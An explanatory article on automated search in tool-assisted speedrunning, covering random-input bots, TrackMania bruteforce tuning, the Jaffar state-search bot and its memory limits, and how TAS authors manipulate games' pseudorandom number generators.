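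The likely reason is that the bot picks the buttons for each frame separately. If a jump requires holding a button for 20 frames, and the button has an even chance of being down on each, the bot produces the full jump about once in a million attempts. Raising the chance to 95 percent per frame produces the 20-frame press in 36 percent of attempts, but then the bot seldom releases the button when it should. Someone who replied in the same thread, and who had written a script but never used Basic Bot, estimated that the tool was useful for maybe ten frames.

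Bisqwit avoided this problem by randomizing whole actions. In his *Rockman* bot, the hero moves left and right for random lengths of time, more often to the right. He may jump once or twice, holding the button for several frames each time, and fire at most two extra shots at any moment. These rules make a plausible sequence far more likely than choosing inputs at random on each frame would. They also limit what the bot can find, and Bisqwit warned that the bot will fail if its author has misunderstood how to reach the goal.

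Potato Stomper suggested using random search to look for glitches without a particular trick in mind. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a bot could repeat the jump at the flagpole thousands of times with small variations and report any attempt where the flag stayed up or the screen went black too soon. The bot's author would have to define normal behavior but wouldn't need to know what the glitch looked like. Potato Stomper guessed that such a bot might have found the flagpole glitch before people did.

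### HappyLee's random jumper

Random search can even get through a whole game if the script saves its progress often enough. HappyLee demonstrated this with SMBbot, a Lua script that plays *Super Mario Bros.* without warps. HappyLee got the idea from watching LuigI/O, a neural network that had played the game tens of thousands of times and still didn't seem to have learned its basic principles. HappyLee meant to write a smarter program that would read the level map and calculate each jump, but started with random jumps. These easily got Mario through level 1-1 and, after many attempts at one pipe in 1-2, through all of World 1, so HappyLee dropped the plan to read the map.

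The script's basic rule is to make a savestate whenever Mario lands, then have him jump at a random moment before he would otherwise die or fall. If he dies or bumps into a wall, the script loads the savestate and tries again, with up to ten attempts from each savestate at first.

Savestates greatly reduce the number of attempts a script needs. Suppose Mario has to make 20 jumps in a row and a random attempt at each succeeds one time in ten. Without savestates, he would complete the sequence about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If the script saves after every successful jump, it needs only 200 jump attempts on average. But the script normally keeps the first jump that works, even if another would have been faster. It follows a single line of play, unlike JaffarPlus, a search bot that stores millions of game states.

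A high wall in level 2-1 defeated the basic rule, and HappyLee added others as new obstacles appeared.

| Obstacle | Added rule |
|---|---|
| A high wall | After more than 99 bumps into the same wall, Mario may touch it, so he can jump off it or use a springboard. After more than 800 bumps without progress, he may touch any wall. |
| Water | Mario swims at random, at either a frequent or an infrequent rate, and the script makes a savestate every two seconds. |
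| Mazes that loop | The script reloads when Mario takes a wrong turn. After more than 20 failures, it returns to the last correct checkpoint or the start of the level. |
| The pipe maze in 8-4 | The script remembers part of the information about where pipes lead, and Mario presses down whenever he lands. |
| A bad landing spot | If Mario keeps dying in similar ways from one savestate, the script can treat landing there as a death. |
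| Enemies and rotating fire bars | After more than 500 deaths from enemies, Mario starts again from a safe point, with left held for a random time of up to two seconds. |
| No progress at all | Every 1,000 unsuccessful deaths, the script goes back to a safe point, usually the start of the level. |

As deaths increase, the script also allows more attempts per savestate and makes Mario more likely to jump on the first frame after landing, which helps with the hard jumps in 4-3. When he falls, it retries a third of the time. Mario starts every level with a backward jump to gain speed, which HappyLee included just for fun.

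HappyLee ran the bot 20 times, and it finished the game each time. It needed between 7,416 and 14,670 retries, with an average of 11,173. The finishing times ranged from 19:25.25 to 19:35.18, with an average of 19:30.49. This range is surprisingly narrow for random play, presumably because Mario spends most of the game running right at full speed, and a jump that seriously interrupts him usually leads to a retry.

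Three of the 20 input files, including the fastest, desynced when HappyLee played them back. Loading savestates while FCEUX records a movie is slow, so the script had stored the inputs itself and written them to a file at the end. HappyLee suspected a bug in either the script or the emulator but couldn't find it. The submitted run was therefore the second fastest, at 19:26.35. It had also needed the fewest retries. HappyLee gives its computing time as 4:49. If this means minutes and seconds, the bot made about 26 retries a second.

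HappyLee concluded from the experiment that a "dumb random jumping bot" can finish the game without information about its location. That is true, but the bot's rules contain a good deal of knowledge about the game. One forum member compared the bot to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers supplied expert knowledge and left the rest to brute force. The comparison fits the later levels better than the first world, where random jumps and savestates were enough.

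TASVideos had little reason to publish the run. It was slower than the warpless TAS by HappyLee and Mars608, and HappyLee's submission text began "Definitely not intended for publication". Masterjun quoted this line and cancelled the submission because it wasn't serious. Other members said that experiments belonged in the site's user files or the game's forum thread. Some also doubted that the bot was new, and Noxxa listed several earlier submissions made by bots. HappyLee replied that some of these repeated a loop for hours without completing a game, and that bots had made only parts of others.

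### Improving a run that already works

Another method starts from a complete sequence of inputs instead of building one. The program changes a few inputs at random, plays the result, and keeps the new version only if it is better. It then repeats the process with whichever version it kept.

TAS players use scripts to search for inputs in *TrackMania*, a series of racing games. According to *Trackmania Nations/United are now internally TASable*, the games' replay files contain only inputs, and playback is fully deterministic. The main tool is TMInterface, which adds savestates and can run the game dozens of times faster than normal, as Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I* describes.

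Exhaustive search is even less practical in TrackMania than on the NES because steering is analog. In *Understanding Bruteforce Intuitively*, SaiMoen counts 131,073 steering values for each tick, which is a hundredth of a second. Trying all of them over four ticks would take about 9.353 billion years at 1,000 attempts a second. TMInterface's search is called "bruteforce", although it tries only random changes to an existing run, known as the base run.

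The user decides which inputs the tool may change and how to score the result. One setting controls roughly how many inputs change in each attempt, and others limit how far a steering value or the timing of a key press can move. Large changes are useful for difficult tricks, where the base run may be very different from the solution. Smaller changes are enough when a run only needs minor improvements.

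Beginners sometimes let the tool change inputs anywhere in a whole race and score each attempt by finishing time. This works badly because a change near the start usually spoils the inputs after it, so the tool rarely finds an improvement that begins early in the run. SaiMoen recommends working on short sections and says that players seldom let the tool change inputs across a section longer than six seconds.

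The player sets the period in which the tool scores the car separately from the period in which it changes inputs. If a player wants to leave a sharp turn as fast as possible, the inputs can change throughout the turn, but the score should come only from the last 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. Otherwise, if the car is fastest before the turn, the tool will improve that speed instead. The tool accepts any change that raises the score, so to keep the car on the intended line, a player can set a minimum speed or draw a box, called a trigger, and have the tool score the car only inside it.

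The game's clock measures race times only to the hundredth of a second, and most small improvements save less than that. TMInterface measures the finish more precisely by halving the car's speed on the last tick before the line. If the car still crosses, it needed no more than half of that tick at its original speed. Repeating the test narrows the time further, and ten rounds would locate the finish to within about a hundred-thousandth of a second. The tool can then keep improvements that the game would not register.

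The search eventually reaches a local optimum, a run that small changes no longer improve even though a very different one might be faster. For example, a car that cuts a corner tightly may reach the next checkpoint sooner but lose the speed it needs afterward. The tool might have to pass through several slower versions to find the wider line, and it rejects each of them. The choice of base run therefore largely decides which optimum the search reaches.

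Players can also change the goal gradually. If a distant target is too small to hit, SaiMoen suggests placing a trigger nearby, searching until the car reaches it, then moving the trigger further away and repeating. Sai-Moen's *Speed Ladder*, an add-on for the tool, does something similar by moving the scoring period after a set number of attempts. For other goals, players can use TMInterface's Python client, which has a function for evaluating each attempt.

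Some attempts are wasted because different inputs can produce the same run, as SaiMoen points out in *Explaining Input Simplification*. The car's wheels turn at a limited rate, so changing a sudden jump in steering may have no effect. Smoothing the inputs beforehand, without changing the result, makes it more likely that the next change will affect the run.

marzojr proposed a related method for console games in *Lua Brute Force Bot*. A genetic algorithm would make 100 to 200 altered copies of an input file, keep the best 20 to 40, and alter those again. Warp objected that the result would be merely good enough, which a person could achieve by hand with less trouble. marzojr replied that it might be faster than anything a person would find, and might reveal tricks whose inputs were too strange for anyone to try.

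Both had a point, but a mutated copy of a whole run would nearly always fail to finish the game. Another member suggested aiming for nearby waypoints instead, such as the next pipe, and trying 200 sequences per round for 10,000 rounds. Each waypoint would then need 2 million attempts, which would take about 28 hours at Bisqwit's rate of twenty a second.

### Running Super Mario 64's code directly

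Running so many trials of *Super Mario 64* in an emulator is slow because the emulator has to translate instructions meant for the Nintendo 64's processor and imitate the rest of the console. A version compiled from the game's decompiled source code, such as *Super Mario 64 Port* for Linux and Windows, avoids this work.

FramePerfection's search programs go further and simulate only parts of the game. To find how Mario can get up a slope, a program needs the code for his movement and the shape of the ground, but it doesn't need to draw the level or play the music. It can also save and restore much less memory between trials. MrWint's simplified model of Mario's movement in *Super Mario Bros.* relied on the same idea.

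The speedup depends on how much of the game the author can leave out. At the rate assumed in the first table, 2 million five-frame sequences a second, the program has a ten-millionth of a second for each frame, or about 400 cycles on a 4 GHz processor core. This might be enough to update a few numbers for position and speed, but hardly enough to emulate a whole console.

The extra speed also helps random search more than exhaustive search. A program that runs ten times as fast can try ten times as many random changes to a run in the same time, but an exhaustive search with a single button gets only about three frames further.

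FramePerfection describes these programs as a very early work in progress and guarantees no particular functionality. Even a finished program could give a wrong answer if it left out something that affected Mario, such as an enemy in his path. The speedrunner therefore has to put the new inputs into the original input file and replay it in an emulator, where such a mistake will show up as a desync.

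## Search bots that store millions of game states

Trying every input sequence repeats a lot of work, because many sequences lead to the same game state. Suppose a game ignores the B button while Mario is in the air. Over ten frames of a jump there are $2^{10}$ ways to press B, and a script that tries them all plays the same ten frames 1,024 times. A program that compares states can detect after one frame that its two branches are identical. It can safely drop one, because what happens next depends only on the current state and the later inputs.

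In the TASVideos forum thread *Algorithm superiority*, CyberShadow describes a solver of this kind for *Kwirk*, a Game Boy puzzle game about pushing blocks. On one level, it examined 97,377,428 states before finding a 180-step solution. If each step had only two sensible moves, there would be about $10^{54}$ sequences of that length. The solver completed 19 levels, and on 5 of them it beat the solutions in the published TAS.

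CyberShadow used breadth-first search, which examines every state the player can reach in one step, then every new state within two steps, and so on. The first solution it finds is the shortest, since it has already checked every state closer to the start. Depth-first search follows one line of play to its end before backing up. It needs very little memory, but its first solution may be much longer than the shortest one.

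In *Kwirk*, a plain step takes 9 frames and filling a hole takes 26, so the solution with the fewest steps may not be the fastest. CyberShadow's solver therefore counted frames. It used 18 frames for filling a hole until another player supplied the correct figure.

Breadth-first search has to store every state it has visited. CyberShadow encoded each one in 10 bytes, so the level above took about a gigabyte, and longer levels needed more memory than the computer had. Bisqwit's solver for another block-pushing game found the best solution to 13 rooms but also ran out of memory on the others.

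### Counting the states in Atari games

Nelson (2021), in *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*, measured how much duplicates reduce the search in 103 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The branching factor is the average number of new states that the player can reach from a given state in one frame. Nelson started each game from its opening, tried every action on every frame, and counted distinct states until there were more than a million. If there are $s$ states after $f$ frames, the branching factor $b$ is the solution of

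$$s \approx 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^f.$$

The games allow between 3 and 18 actions per frame, but the median branching factor is only 1.19, and 79 of the 103 games have a branching factor below 2.

| Game | Actions per frame | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|
| *Haunted House* | 18 | 7.70 |
| *Boxing* | 18 | 3.92 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 18 | 1.45 |
| *Breakout* | 4 | 1.30 |
| *Seaquest* | 18 | 1.08 |
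| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 9 | 1.03 |

Some of the reduction comes from different inputs that have the same result. In *Tetris*, two clockwise turns of a piece often have the same effect as two counterclockwise turns. Games also sometimes ignore inputs. *Q\*bert* ignores them during a jump, and the fire button in *Space Invaders* has no effect while the player's last shot is still in the air.

With 18 actions and no duplicates, a search would pass a million states on the fifth frame. At the median branching factor, it takes 69 frames. These factors are averages over the start of each game, so a busy moment later may branch much more. Even a branching factor of 1.19 gives exponential growth, and would produce about $10^{45}$ states if it continued for ten seconds. Removing duplicates therefore lets a search cover many more frames, but not a whole game.

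### The algorithm of Jaffar

Alexander Lyashuk, known as crem, wrote the first bot of this type for *Prince of Persia*, a platform game in which the hero has an hour to rescue a princess. It used SDLPoP, an open-source version of the game rebuilt from the DOS original. Sergio Martin, known on TASVideos as eien86, developed the idea into Jaffar, named after the game's villain. Its successor, JaffarPlus, also handles games for the NES, Super Nintendo, Sega Genesis and Atari 2600. When Martin released JaffarPlus to the community, he warned that it had little documentation and that new users would find it hard to learn.

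The user gives Jaffar a savestate and a script of rules for the level. Rules mark failures such as the hero's death, mark the goal, and can award points for steps along the way. In simplified form, the bot then does this:

```
current = the starting savestate
seen = the hash of the starting savestate

repeat for each frame:
    next = an empty list
    for each state in current:
        for each allowed input:
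            load the state
            hold the input and advance one frame
            compute the hash of the new state
            if the hash is in seen: skip this state
            add the hash to seen
            apply the rules
            if the hero has failed: skip this state
            if he has reached the goal: print the inputs and stop
            compute the score and add the state to next
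    if next is empty: stop without a solution
    current = the best-scoring states in next that fit in memory
```

A hash is a short number that the bot computes from the values in a state. Equal states always have equal hashes, so the bot can look up one number instead of comparing whole states. Two different states can share a hash by accident, and the bot then wrongly drops one of them. This is rare if the hash is long enough. With 64-bit hashes and a billion states, the chance of any accidental match is about 3 percent.

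In a small example, Mario moves along a row of four squares. He starts on square 2, a key lies on square 1, and a locked door fills square 4. On each frame he can step left, step right or stand still. A state consists of his square and whether he has the key.

| Frame | Inputs tried | New states | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | square 1 with the key; square 3 without it | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | square 2 with the key | 5 |
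| 3 | 3 | square 3 with the key | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | the open door | 2 |

The bot finds the shortest solution, one step left and three steps right, after 15 trials. There are 81 possible sequences of four inputs.

### What the hash can ignore

If the hash left out the key, square 2 with the key would have the same hash as the starting state. The bot would discard that state on frame 2, have no states left, and stop without a solution. The hash therefore must cover every value that can affect what happens later.

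Finding all these values is hard. The Atari's 128 bytes of memory don't always hold the complete state of a game, although researchers often treat them as if they do. Nelson points out that they omit the dial's position in the six games in the collection that use a paddle, a controller with a dial. The dial keeps its position between frames, so two moments with identical memory can develop differently.

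On a console, subpixels are easy to miss. In the earlier *Super Mario World* example, Mario's two approaches to the wall started a fraction of a pixel apart. A hash made from whole pixels would be the same for both starting states, so the bot would keep only the one it reached first, possibly the one from which Mario can't jump off the wall.

If the stored state includes too much, the bot treats equivalent positions as different. The Atari emulator's savestates contain the frame number, so a position that the player can reach on frame 5 or frame 6 counts as two states. If Mario stood still in the four-square game, he would produce a "new" state on every frame. Values that affect only the picture or sound can be just as wasteful, and the author can safely leave them out after confirming that the game never uses them for anything else.

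Many games update a random number on every frame that matters only a little, though it may determine what an enemy does a minute later. If the hash includes that number, the bot can hardly ever match a state with one from an earlier frame. Leaving it out produces many more matches, but the bot then discards the state after the hero has waited one frame as a duplicate of the state before the wait, even if waiting would have made a guard step aside. A bot's author may still leave the number out because including it would fill the memory too soon.

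### Choosing which states to keep

Memory fills up quickly in any long search, and from then on what the bot can find depends on the scoring function. Suppose the bot can store only one state in the four-square game. If the score is the number of Mario's square, the bot keeps square 3 after the first frame and discards square 1, where he has the key, so it never opens the door. If having the key adds ten points, the bot keeps square 1 and finds the shortest solution.

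In *Automated generation of Manic Miner speedrun/walkthrough*, Crem gives a complete scoring function for *Manic Miner*, a platform game for the ZX Spectrum home computer. The game's hero, Willy, has to collect every item on a level before he can leave.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Each item that Willy has collected | +1.0 |
| Willy is at a position that the search has never reached before | +0.9 |
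| Other states on the same frame have Willy at the same position | −0.01 for the second state, −0.02 for the third, and so on |
| The search reached this position on earlier frames | −0.003 per frame |
| Willy is jumping or falling | about −0.001 |

Most of these rules keep the stored states varied. *Manic Miner* has platforms that crumble under Willy's feet, and each combination of damaged platforms makes a different state. Without the penalties, thousands of states with Willy in one spot and different damage elsewhere could fill the memory. Go-Explore, a method from machine-learning research, also stores states from many different places so it can return to them.

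The same rules have side effects. A crumbling platform takes eight frames to collapse, and Willy's position doesn't change while he waits on it, so the bot tends to avoid routes that depend on one. It also moves him back and forth instead of letting him stand still. Speedrunners liked this in *Prince of Persia*, because a fixed series of small movements is easier to time than a pause. Despite these faults, the first *Manic Miner* results matched the highest scores that players on the forum had reported. A score that rewards quick gains too strongly can cause worse problems, as eien86 later found in *Pac-Man Championship Edition*.

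Trying fewer inputs also saves work, but it can make the bot miss solutions. Crem at first made the bot press nothing while Willy was in the air, which made the search about 2.5 times as fast. But Willy can land and jump again within a single step of the game, and the bot checked whether he was airborne only at the beginning of the step. It therefore missed jumps that a player could make, so Crem turned the shortcut off.

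### When the memory is full

Once the bot starts discarding states because of their scores, it is no longer guaranteed to find the fastest solution, because the best route may pass through a state that scored poorly. It can also fail to find any solution when one exists. Computer scientists call this method beam search. All the stored states belong to the same frame, as in breadth-first search, and the bot ranks them by how promising they look, as in best-first search. More memory usually improves the result, but not always, because the descendants of the extra states compete for places on later frames.

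A\*, the standard best-first method, would still guarantee the shortest solution. It ranks each state by the frames used so far plus an estimate of the frames remaining, and the guarantee holds if the estimate is never too high. But A\* has to store every state it generates, so it runs into the same limit.

Making each state smaller lets a bot store more of them before it runs out of memory. According to its documentation, SergioMartin86's *Jaffar* stores only the bytes in which a state differs from the starting savestate, using 3 bytes per difference. A full *Prince of Persia* savestate takes 2,714 bytes, so a limit of 200 differences reduces it to 600. The list of moves adds one byte for every two frames, or 681 bytes on a level of 1,362 frames. At the combined 1,281 bytes per state, a gigabyte would hold fewer than 800,000 states. The user can turn off the move list to save space, but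 the bot then produces no input sequence.

Other search methods recover the inputs without storing them for every state. *A\*+BFHS* (2022) describes a method in which the program keeps one layer of states about halfway to the goal and records which of them each later state came from. When the program reaches the goal, it knows one state in the middle of the route. It then searches again from the start to that state and from that state to the goal, and repeats this until it has the whole route. This saves memory but takes more computing time.

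The hashes take up memory too, so Jaffar lets the user limit how many frames of them to keep (100 in the documentation's example). Zhou and Hansen (2006) report in *Breadth-first heuristic search* that storing only the states on or near the edge of a search can greatly reduce the memory it needs. But such a search can miss some duplicates when moves can't be undone, and games have many moves of this kind, such as breaking a block. With a limit of 100 frames, Jaffar won't recognize a state on frame 200 that first appeared on frame 50. The later copy can't finish sooner than the original, so in a complete breadth-first search it would only waste time. But when memory is full, it may take the place of a state that leads to a better route.

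### Prince of Persia

eien86 (2021), in *eien86's DOS Prince of Persia in 13:08.53*, applied Jaffar to every level of the game on a supercomputer. The hero finishes in 12:10 on the game's own clock, 27 seconds faster than the live record of the time and 9 seconds faster than the sum of the best segments by human players.

Players had already found the route and improved it over decades. They found the largest new skips, on levels 4, 7 and 8, by studying the game frame by frame and with memory debuggers. eien86 restricted the bot's search to this route, and the bot refined the hero's movement and found ways past the guards that depended on random numbers.

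| Level | Frames in the solution | Trials | Trials per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 243 | 16.6 billion | 68 million |
| 8 | 755 | 115.1 billion | 152 million |
| 9 | 1,362 | 101.6 billion | 75 million |
| Copy protection | 107 | 5 million | 47,000 |

The total for the game is about 818 billion trials. eien86 also writes that the search needed a few trillion states per level, which doesn't fit these counts.

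According to eien86, the bot proved by brute force that the route on level 1 is optimal. At most, the proof covers the inputs and the part of the level that he let the bot search. It is valid only if the bot never discarded a state because of its score, and he doesn't report whether it did. There is some reason to suspect that it did, because level 9 is 5.6 times as long as level 1 and took only 6.1 times as many trials. If the bot kept every state, the number of trials would normally grow much faster than the length of the level. A memory limit that held both searches to a similar number of states per frame would explain this. So would a route so narrow that there were few states to find, in which case the proof could still be valid.

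In a post on an earlier version of the run, eien86, in *[TAS] Prince of Persia (DOS, 1990) any% by eien86 in 12:09.333*, expected that better use of memory would allow searches 10 to 100 times as wide and might reveal new skips. This is plausible, because a wider search can keep more of the unusual states that don't immediately look useful. The extra memory would help much less with a proof, because at the median branching factor of the Atari games, 100 times as much memory extends a complete search by about 26 frames.

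These searches also depend on a fast copy of the game. Crem's bot ran *Prince of Persia* at 800,000 frames a second with SDLPoP, but only 2,000 in *Manic Miner*, where it had to emulate the ZX Spectrum's processor. JaffarPlus partly offsets the slowness of emulation by using a fast NES emulator and many processor cores. *eien86's NES Pac-Man (Tengen) "single level" in 00:36.36* reports 1.35 million states a second on 64 cores. At that speed, the 78.6 billion trials for the level would take about 16 hours.

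A search bot that works on one version of a game may not work on another. In *eien86's Amiga Prince of Persia in 18:36.62*, eien86 (2025) writes that he could not use JaffarPlus on the Amiga version of *Prince of Persia* because its guards use random numbers differently. He reproduced the route of his DOS run by hand.

### Metroid in 2025

Around 2023, the TAS author Alyosha asked eien86 for help with the NES game *Metroid*. Using a door trick adapted from a tutorial by the speedrunner CHX42, Alyosha could reach the boss Kraid 293 frames sooner. During the long climb after the fight, however, the earlier arrival changed the random numbers and the lag (frames on which the console can't finish its work in time). Together, these changes could easily add more time than the trick had saved.

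eien86 (2025) recounts in *eien86, Alyosha & The8bitbeast's NES Metroid in 07:52.69* that he tried for weeks to redo the climb with JaffarPlus and failed. The bot still lacked many of its later techniques, and his computer couldn't hold enough states. He returned to the project in 2025 with a better bot and a machine with 128 cores and 512 GB of memory, which examined 2.1 million states a second. Even that much memory is small for such a search. If each state took 2,048 bytes, the size of the NES's working memory, 512 GB would hold 250 million states, which the machine could examine in two minutes.

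eien86 therefore used the existing TAS by The8bitbeast as a guide. He had the bot follow it closely and save a frame or two wherever possible, and he credited The8bitbeast as a co-author. The work still took weeks, with the bot running or eien86 adjusting its settings around the clock. He also had to learn how the game's random numbers and lag work, because without that knowledge the bot kept finding savings that later rooms cancelled.

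He submitted the run on 31 August 2025. It takes 7:52.69, which is 4.69 seconds (282 frames) faster than The8bitbeast's 7:57.38. The door trick alone saved 293 frames, so the rest of the run lost about 11. According to eien86, the bot gained and lost frames against the old run, was level with it at the start of the last fight, and then lost a few. Emulation may explain part of the loss, since he used a different NES core and had to adjust for some lag frames when he moved the old inputs to it.

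The bot therefore saved no time overall beyond the trick. It did find inputs for the rooms after Kraid that kept nearly all of the 293 frames, and on the climb it beat the old run by a few frames.

nymx, who judged the submission, wrote that the bot had "proved the run is highly optimized over all the common areas". The result does suggest that few small improvements remain close to the old run, at least for this bot. It is much weaker evidence about routes that differ from the old run, since eien86 had told the bot to stay near it. nymx also noticed that gains in one room often disappeared in the next, apparently because the hallways have something like a frame rule.

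## Controlling random numbers through input timing

In *Metroid*, a change in the random numbers could have cancelled the time saved by a faster route. TAS makers who know how a game produces its random numbers can often choose better numbers, which they call luck manipulation.

On a console without an outside source of randomness, a game's random numbers come from a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG). It keeps a value in memory, called its state, and uses a fixed formula to turn each state into the next. The first state is called the seed. If two playthroughs start from the same seed and the generator has taken the same number of steps when an enemy dies, the enemy drops the same item in both.

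A player therefore has three ways to change the result. If the generator advances on every frame, the player can wait. If it advances only when the game uses a number, the player can take an action that uses one. In some games the player can also change the seed.

### A generator small enough to work by hand

Many games use a linear congruential generator. It multiplies the state $x$ by a constant, adds another, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third:

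$$x' = (ax + c) \bmod m.$$

Take $a = 5$, $c = 3$ and $m = 16$, and start at 7. Since 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, and 38 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 16, the next state is 6. Continuing in this way gives

7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4,

and then 7 again.

Suppose an enemy drops a key when the generator returns 12 or more, a one-in-four chance. With the state at 7, the next number is 6, so an enemy killed now drops nothing. The first number that would drop a key comes six places after that. If the generator steps once per frame, the player can wait six frames before the kill. If it steps only on demand and each shot uses up a number, the player can fire six extra shots. If the seed had been 5, the first number would have been 12.

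Real generators use much larger constants. According to Masterjun's *How to determine the formula for a random number generator?*, *Paper Mario: The Thousand-Year Door* uses $a$ = 1,103,515,245, $c$ = 12,345 and $m = 2^{32}$, which is about 4.3 billion. Real generators can still alternate between odd and even numbers, as the toy version does. This is common when $m$ is a power of two, according to TASVideos. A game that tossed a coin by checking whether such a number was odd would always alternate between heads and tails, so careful programmers use only the higher bits.

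### The shift register in Super Mario Bros.

*Super Mario Bros.* uses a linear feedback shift register, a row of bits that move one place along at each step. The last bit drops out, and the XOR of two chosen bits enters at the front. Ngo and Williams illustrate this in *Entropy Lost* with a row of four bits, in which the new bit is the XOR of the third and fourth. If the row is 0101, the third and fourth bits differ, so the new bit is 1 and the row becomes 1010. The next rows are 1101, 1110 and 1111. After 15 steps the row is 0101 again, having taken every value except 0000, which leads only to itself.

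The register in *Super Mario Bros.* does the same with 15 bits, using the seventh and the fifteenth:

$$s'_1 = s_7 \oplus s_{15}, \qquad s'_{i+1} = s_i.$$

The random number sequence repeats after $2^{15} - 1 = 32{,}767$ steps. At one step per frame, that takes just over nine minutes, so HappyLee and Mars608's 24,429-frame run ends before the sequence starts again.

The game's programmers set aside more memory than this register needs. The game's code shifts seven bytes, or 56 bits (Ngo and Williams count eight bytes in a caption). But the two bits that determine each new bit are in the first two bytes, and bits shift from there into the other five, which only store old results. Ngo and Williams trace the same mistake back to *Donkey Kong*, which reserved 64 bits. They found code for the 15-bit register in 207 titles, with or without the wasted memory. When they removed the randomness from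 *Super Mario Bros.* by holding one byte of the register at zero, Bowser's flames always took the lowest of their three possible heights.

The *Super Mario Bros* page of the SDA Knowledge Base, Speed Demos Archive's wiki, describes the game's randomness as purely frame-based, so an enemy behaves the same way whenever the player reaches it on the same frame after a reset. Because of the frame rule, even live runners can work out which frame they are on, and they use this to get safely past the Hammer Bros. in level 8-3.

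*Super Mario 64* has its own random number generator, which scrambles a 16-bit state with shifts and XORs and has a few special cases. *mario kart64 rng in Go* (jzelinskie, 2017) is a translation of it into Go. One special case replaces the state 22,026 with 0 before the calculation, so both states lead to the same next number. The generator therefore never produces at least one of the 65,536 possible values, and its cycle must be shorter than 65,536 numbers.

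Many things in the game draw from this one sequence. For example, each walking bomb uses a number on every frame to determine whether it blinks, according to gamestartup's *Mario 64's hidden RNG decoded*, which reports on a video by pannenkoek2012.

### When the generator steps

What a lucky result costs depends mostly on when the generator steps. TASVideos distinguishes four cases in role-playing games.

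| The generator changes | Example | How an author gets a different number |
|---|---|---|
| on every frame | *Shining Force 2* | by waiting |
| with the player's inputs | *Shining Force 1* | by pressing different buttons before the event, without delaying it |
| with the processor time left over in each frame | *Dragon Warrior 1* | by waiting, or by pressing buttons that slightly change the processor's work |
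| only when the game needs a number | *Chrono Trigger* | by doing something that uses up numbers, which often takes time |

The author can test for these cases with a savestate. If different buttons lead to different results on the same frame, the generator probably depends on input or processor time. To find its address, the author searches memory for a value that changes at the right moments, then uses a script to hold that value constant. If waiting or pressing buttons no longer changes the outcome, but changing the constant does, the address is probably the right one.

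The author also has to know when the game determines a random outcome. In one of TASVideos' examples, a slow Pokémon holds an item called Quick Claw, which gives it a one-in-four chance of attacking first. However many frames the author waits in the battle menu before choosing an attack, the Pokémon always goes second. The game determined the outcome before the menu opened, so the author has to change something earlier.

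TASVideos' main example of luck manipulation is a TAS of *Dragon Warrior*. The hero avoids every unwanted fight by stopping for a frame or two at various points. In the other fights, the author makes every attack a critical hit by scrolling through the menu and waiting for the right frame. The enemies also start with as little health as possible. But the author can only choose among results that the game's formula allows, so waiting can't make a hit exceed the maximum damage.

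### The cost of waiting

If an event has a chance of 1 in 256 on each frame, the chance that it has come up at least once after $n$ frames is

$$1 - \left(\frac{255}{256}\right)^n.$$

This reaches one half at about 177 frames, or 3 seconds. For a 90 percent chance, the author should expect to wait up to 588 frames, nearly 10 seconds. In a run where people work for weeks to save a few frames, that is an enormous price. (The calculation treats the numbers as independent, which is only roughly true of a fixed sequence.)

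Suppose instead that the generator depends on the player's inputs, and that one button does nothing else during the eight frames before the event. The author can press or release it on each frame, which gives $2^8 = 256$ input sequences that all reach the event at the same time. The chance that at least one of them produces the event is 63 percent. With ten such frames there are 1,024 sequences, and the chance rises to 98 percent. A script making twenty attempts a second could try them all in under a minute, and the run would lose no time.

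In games that generate random numbers only when needed, harmless actions can also control the outcome. *How exactly does Luck Manipulation work?*, a thread on the TASVideos forum, gives the example of *Castlevania: Dawn of Sorrow*, which uses a random number to pick the sound each time the hero, Soma, grunts. A speedrunner who can see that the third number from now gives the right item can have Soma grunt twice first to use up the two numbers before it.

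Several unlikely events in a row are much easier to get if the author can change something between them. TASVideos gives the example of three events that each have a 1 in 16 chance, where the author can change the outcome only by waiting. If the author can wait only before the first event, the chance of getting all three is 1 in 4,096, and the average wait is over a minute. Waiting before each event separately reduces the average total to 45 frames.

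### Why saved frames disappear

Saving time early in a run changes the random numbers that later events draw, which can cancel the gain. Suppose the toy generator starts at 7 and steps once per frame, and a boss leaves an easy opening if it draws 12 or more. In the existing run, the boss draws the fourteenth number, 13, so it leaves the opening.

Now the author saves one frame before the fight. The boss draws the thirteenth number, 2, and the easiest fix is to wait one frame, which loses the frame just saved. Saving two, three or four frames is no better, because the boss then draws 3, 0 or 9, respectively. If the author can save a fifth frame, the boss draws 14, and the run keeps all five saved frames.

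This makes some small improvements worth keeping even if they save no time yet. If the generator advances only when the game calls it, the author can also spoil a later event with a change that saves no time, such as removing a grunt.

### Planning a route from the formula

Once an author knows the formula, a program can calculate the numbers without running the game. It can also go backward. For a linear congruential generator, this requires a number $a^{-1}$ that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by $a$ and divided by $m$:

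$$x = a^{-1}(x' - c) \bmod m.$$

In the toy generator, $a^{-1}$ is 13, because 5 × 13 = 65. The state before 12 is therefore 13 × 9 = 117, which leaves a remainder of 5, as in the list. The shift register in *Super Mario Bros.* is just as easy to reverse. All the bits move back one place, and the missing bit is $s_{15} = s'_1 \oplus s'_8$. The Atari game *Pitfall!* runs its register backward during play. As devnonsense explains, its programmer had no room to store 255 screens, so the game calculates each screen from the previous one and reverses the calculation when the hero turns back.

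TAS authors have less need to go backward because they have savestates, but they can use the formula to choose a seed. On the TASVideos forum, DrD2k9, who was planning a run of a game whose generator uses the rule $x' = 31821x \bmod 65536$, describes one spreadsheet that shows which states make a character called Arnoid arrive after two seconds, and another that would show which clock setting leads to those states. Because this rule adds no constant, a generator seeded with 0, 16,384, 32,768 or 49,152 stays at that value forever.

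Live runners can't choose inputs frame by frame, so they usually can't control a generator that changes on every frame. A generator that advances only when the game needs a number is easier, because they only have to perform the right actions in the right order. SDA Knowledge Base's *Random Number Generators* explains how to plan this for *Hagane*, a Super Nintendo action game whose generator always starts from zero. Suppose the 92nd and 104th numbers both make an enemy drop a bomb. Killing a bird uses 82 numbers, small effects use 4 more, and killing a swordsman uses 6, which brings the count to 92. Killing two more swordsmen brings it to 104.

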